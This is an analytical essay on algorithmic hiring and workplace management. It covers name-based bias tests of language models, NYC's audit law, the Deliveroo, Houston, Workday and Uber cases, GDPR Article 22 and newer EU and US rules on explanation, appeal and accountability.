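Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and created pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

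GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

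Researchers who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white applicants. The 36% callback gap that the OECD paper cites is a relative figure, so it can't be compared directly with gaps in percentage points. In a well-known 2004 experiment, for example, white applicants got 50% more callbacks than Black applicants, but the gap was about 3.2 percentage points because few applicants of either race got a callback.

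These results do not fit the argument that AI repeats past discrimination, since the later models show either no bias or the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' adjustments caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and their claim about a change between model generations depends on a single model from 2023. The worry about scale still applies, because an employer that uses one of these models for every vacancy applies the same bias to every applicant, whichever group it favours.

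In one experiment, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for the same CV with and without a name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified CV a lower score when it had a name, whether the name was male or female, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or white. A Claude model gave a well-qualified CV a higher score with a man's or a woman's name than with none, while a DeepSeek model did so only with a woman's name. A test that only compares Black and white names could miss Gemini's lower scores for named CVs, because they occurred with both groups of names.

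Both experiments come close to testing counterfactual fairness, since the two CVs differ only in the name. They would not detect a model that penalised a women's chess club, as Amazon's tool did, because the club would appear on both. They also can't measure equalised odds, because nobody knows which of the invented candidates would have been good at the job.

### Audits and the New York law

An employer could use an algorithmic audit to check its own system for both problems. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues say that the auditor should be independent and have access to the data, the code and the model, and that the analysis should be representative. The auditor should also check, as far as possible, that nobody has manipulated the data. The paper warns that narrow or weak standards could turn audits into box-ticking.

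New York City has tried to make such audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

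The audit has to report how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. It must then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no pass mark. It doesn't require error rates, so the tool in the worked example would look fine. The law also leaves out age and disability.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 published audits, in 44 reports, in a search that ran until November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. The audits did worst on representativeness. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so a firm can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the scores at random.

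In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if these applicants all belonged to whichever group was being compared, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The figure was 28% if they resembled the applicants whose details were known. Privacy and fairness conflict here because an auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

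The law requires an independent auditor, but the auditor can calculate the required statistics without seeing the code or the model. The law also does little to stop anyone from choosing the data that give the best result. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to check what changed.

Few employers seem to have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them reportedly use software to track applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance*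 (2024) is named after its finding that when an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI, a company that carries out these bias audits, that the person who answered one call told the caller to complain to the employer.

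The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap, because rejected applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that in October 2026 the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was promoting an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Enforcing Local Law 144 would have to include looking for employers who have published nothing.

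### Deliveroo's shift ranking

An audit under the New York law would probably have missed the problem with Frank, an algorithm the food delivery platform Deliveroo used in Italy. Frank scored riders on reliability and engagement, and those with high scores could book shifts first. A rider's reliability score fell if they did not log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked shift, and their engagement score rose if they often worked at peak times.

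Salvi Del Pero and colleagues report that a court in Bologna found Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders, in a case brought by a trade union. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Deliveroo's algorithm, Frank, treated riders who missed a shift because of illness, an emergency or a strike the same as riders who missed one without such a reason.

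The court objected that Frank ignored the reason for an absence. This is a hard case because Frank applied the same rule to everyone, and the objection did not depend on biased training data or on a proxy for sex or race. The "unawareness" approach removes information to make a system fairer, but here the rule was unfair because information was missing.

Deliveroo, which had stopped using Frank in November 2020, pointed out that the court had relied on hypothetical cases instead of actual riders. That complaint is reasonable, because nobody showed how many riders had lost shifts through illness or strikes. A platform also has a legitimate interest in knowing who will turn up. But to show what the rule would do to a rider who went on strike, the union needed only to know how the rule worked, which workers often can't find out.

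## Explanation, appeal and responsibility for decisions

The Italian union could challenge Deliveroo's ranking because it knew the rule. Workers who don't know how a system judged them may want an explanation of why it produced its result. They may also want a way to appeal the result and have it changed, and somebody who is accountable for it.

Workers can get an explanation for a decision, a chance to appeal it or a clear answer about who is responsible without getting all three. In August 2021 the software company Xsolla dismissed about 150 employees by email after an AI-based audit of their productivity, which used data such as their time on email and activity in online meetings. The staff had not known about the system. According to Salvi Del Pero and colleagues, the chief executive's email attributed the dismissals to a drop in productivity since the move to remote work. The employees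 had a rough explanation and knew who had dismissed them, but they had no chance to contest the data first. The chief executive offered to review complaints only after a media outcry.

### Explaining a refused promotion

The 2022 paper describes several kinds of explanation and uses a refused promotion as its example. Suppose a program scores candidates for a supervisor's job and recommends anyone with at least 70 points. An employee scores 61, and the manager turns her down. The employer could explain this in three ways:

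| Kind of explanation | What the employee learns |
|---|---|
| What the system optimises | The program looks for people who are likely to stay in the job for two years |
| Which factors counted, and how much | Her reviews earned her 40 points, her English 9, and her four years in her present role 12 |
| What would have changed the outcome | With three more years in her present role, she would have reached 70 |

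Knowing the program's objective gives her a reason to question the whole exercise, since people who stay a long time are not necessarily good supervisors. The list of factors helps her check the facts. If she has been in her role for seven years, but the personnel records left out three years at another branch, she can see both the error and its effect. The third kind, called a counterfactual explanation, is the easiest to act on, but the employer chooses which route to promotion to mention. Nine more points for English would also have got her the promotion.

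These explanations are exact because the program only adds up points. Many machine-learning models are too complex to explain exactly, so developers may build a simpler model that roughly imitates the complex one and explain the simpler one instead. That explanation may be wrong about this employee.

Salvi Del Pero and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually give workers more systematic explanations than traditional management does. This is plausible, because an employer can add three years of experience to a worker's data and rerun the program to see whether the decision changes, but can't test a manager's judgement in the same way. Workers still need someone to correct their records and reconsider decisions. When face-scanning software locked Uber Eats couriers out of their accounts, the options for appeal did not allow for the possibility that the software was wrong.

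### Trade secrets and the Houston teachers

Companies often refuse to explain their algorithms because the code is proprietary. According to the paper, they could still disclose part of the system to everyone, or all of it to a limited audience. They could also name the factors the system uses but not their weights, as food manufacturers list ingredients without giving the recipe. With the list of factors and her own data, the employee in the example could find the three missing years. She would need an expert with access to the weights to tell whether those missing years were why she was not promoted.

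A case in Houston shows that a partial explanation can be of little use. Between 2011 and 2015 the school district rated teachers partly with a program from the company SAS. The program compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average and adjusted the result for statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings, although a score of −2.01 is not meaningfully different from −1.99. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

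Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. Under Texas law, they could also demand a hearing and cross-examine witnesses before losing their jobs. But SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Even when the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's scores. Teachers therefore could not use the explanation or the appeal to find out whether a score was right.

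The 2022 paper says the court put the teachers' rights above the developer's intellectual property and gave them a right to verify the scores. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), however, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed only the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to continue. It rejected their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The judge wrote that if secret algorithms made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The paper also implies that Houston dropped the program because SAS refused to disclose its code after the ruling, but the district said it had ended the contract in 2016, the year before the ruling.

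The judge's remedy answers the trade-secret objection better than a list of ingredients does. A supplier may keep its secret, but an employer that can't justify a dismissal without it should not be able to dismiss anyone on that basis. A New Zealand court took a similar view in 2013, when it overturned a dismissal that relied partly on a psychometric test the employer could not explain. However, the Houston argument would not help the staff of a private company, because the constitutional right to due process protects people only against public bodies.

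### Employer or supplier

Salvi Del Pero and colleagues also ask whether the programmers, the company that developed the system or the employer that uses it should be responsible for a wrong decision. Individual programmers have little money, and may not understand what a system has learned. A developer can say that its program worked in testing and failed only because the employer's data were different. They expect most of the responsibility to fall on employers, and worry that small firms could not afford the lawsuits. Small firms also tend to buy ready-made systems, which they can do little to inspect or change.

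A US lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, may shift some of this responsibility to suppliers. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. The court decided in 2024 that Workday was not an "employment agency" under discrimination law. But it found that Workday could plausibly be an "agent" of its customers, because they had allegedly delegated the traditional employer's role of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

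In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to another, but the court found that Mobley had adequately alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The group could be very large, as Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights). That figure does not show how many of the applications AI had assessed.

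Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, HR Dive reported. Mobley's lawyers filed a third amended complaint in March 2026 (cited in Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In April the two sides were still gathering evidence and nobody had reported a trial date, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*.

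These rulings allow applicants to sue a supplier as an employer's agent, but they do not establish that Workday discriminated. If the theory succeeds, it would suit cases where one program rejects the same people at many firms, because the supplier can test the program on all the applicants while each employer sees only its own. Employers should still remain responsible, because they often choose what a tool predicts and they decide how much weight to give its score.

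### What a human reviewer adds

A common way to secure accountability is to give a person a role in the decision. A human "in the loop" has to approve each decision, while a human "on the loop" can watch the decisions and step in. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues say that this person would take responsibility for a poor decision, but that it may be unclear which decisions need such a person. Reviewers may also simply agree with the software.

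In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that adding a person without a bias of their own may not remove the software's bias. It does not show how often recruiters follow biased recommendations, because participants were not hiring for real jobs and 90% is the top of the range.

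Reviewers at work can also have reasons to agree with a system's output. Houston's school district judged principals partly on whether the district got rid of enough low-scoring teachers. The district argued that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider, but the judge wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard it. Reviewers need the time and information to reach a different conclusion, and must be able to do so without being punished, because otherwise they mainly serve to take the blame for the employer's decisions.

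### Testing existing law: Uber and Article 22

The paper's remedies, in order, are enforcing existing law, general AI law, and workplace rules and agreements. One of its main examples of existing law is GDPR Article 22, which, according to the paper, "pretty much rules out" fully automated management in the EU.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. It also doesn't apply when a human plays a real part in the decision, so its reach depends heavily on what courts accept as a real part.

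The paper's account of the main case is wrong. It reports that a Dutch court ordered Uber to reinstate four drivers, three from the UK and one from Portugal, because an algorithm alone had dismissed them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) gives the same account. Both seem to have merged two cases. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, the order covered six drivers, five British and one Dutch. The headline of the news report that the paper cites counts only the five British drivers. The order was also a default judgment, which the court issued because Uber had not appeared, so it is weak evidence of what Article 22 prohibits. Uber said it had not known about the case and would try to have the judgment set aside, while the drivers' lawyer said bailiffs had delivered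 the papers to its headquarters.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against four drivers on whether Uber's decisions about them were automated. Uber's software had flagged them for suspected fraud, but two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court found that drivers had been subject to automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them.

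The four Uber drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had breached Article 22 in three of their cases. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber could not show how its employees had influenced these decisions, or that anyone had asked the three drivers for their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver, which made real human involvement plausible. For the others, the court saw no proof that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. The court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding all information from the three drivers. Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

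The two courts differed mainly over proof. The lower court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. Drivers can't supply that evidence because they never see the review, so Article 22 protects them only if the company has to prove that its reviewers do more than click "approve".

The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened Article 22 in two cases about credit checks. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a supplier's hiring score could count as an automated decision even if a recruiter formally rejects the applicant, though the court did not rule on hiring. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their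 data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the result may be, which supports the paper's counterfactual explanations. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. This is close to the paper's idea of a limited audience.

Enforcement has been slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending or removing drivers without any human involvement. The case began with a French complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber plans to appeal and denies ever automating permanent removals. It calls the fine disproportionate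 because few drivers were affected, with 126 removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

If the authority is right, Article 22 did not stop a large company from automating these decisions for years. But the size of the fine gives other employers a strong reason to check their own systems, so the case supports the paper's demand for enforcement more than its confidence in what the law had already achieved. Drivers are also testing the reach of Article 22 through a collective claim in the Netherlands, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), which alleges that Uber breaches it by setting pay and allocating rides automatically.

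### What new laws add

The second step, general AI law, has taken longer than planned. The EU's AI Act classes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring at work as high-risk. Critics complained that the 2021 draft required little of employers beyond following the developer's instructions. The final Act also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

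These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for AI in employment now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. That is more than five years after the paper came out, and until then workers in the EU will rely mostly on older laws such as the GDPR.

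The AI Act also doesn't cover software, such as the warehouse timer, that only follows rules written by people. The Act would probably cover the promotion program in the example only if the program had learned the points from data, rather than the personnel department choosing them. Article 22 doesn't make this distinction, which is a good reason to start with existing law.

Workplace rules are the paper's third step. Since January 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. Later in 2020, Maryland banned face recognition in job interviews unless the applicant signs a waiver. Neither law covers what happens to an applicant who refuses. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective from January 2026, relies less on consent. It prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory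 effect and requires them to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

Spain gave the right to information to workers' representatives instead. Since August 2021 employers have had to tell them about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs, but the representatives do not get a veto. Unions and business associations negotiated the law together. It covers companies in general, although the paper describes it as a duty on platforms. Unlike Article 22, it also applies to algorithms that only assist a human decision, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

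The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses the problem in the Uber cases more directly. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, the platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review. The directive covers automated systems whether or not they use AI, but only on digital labour platforms, so it does not protect a warehouse employee or someone refused a promotion in an office. In December 2025, the European Commission began consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, which could extend rules on algorithmic management to other workplaces.
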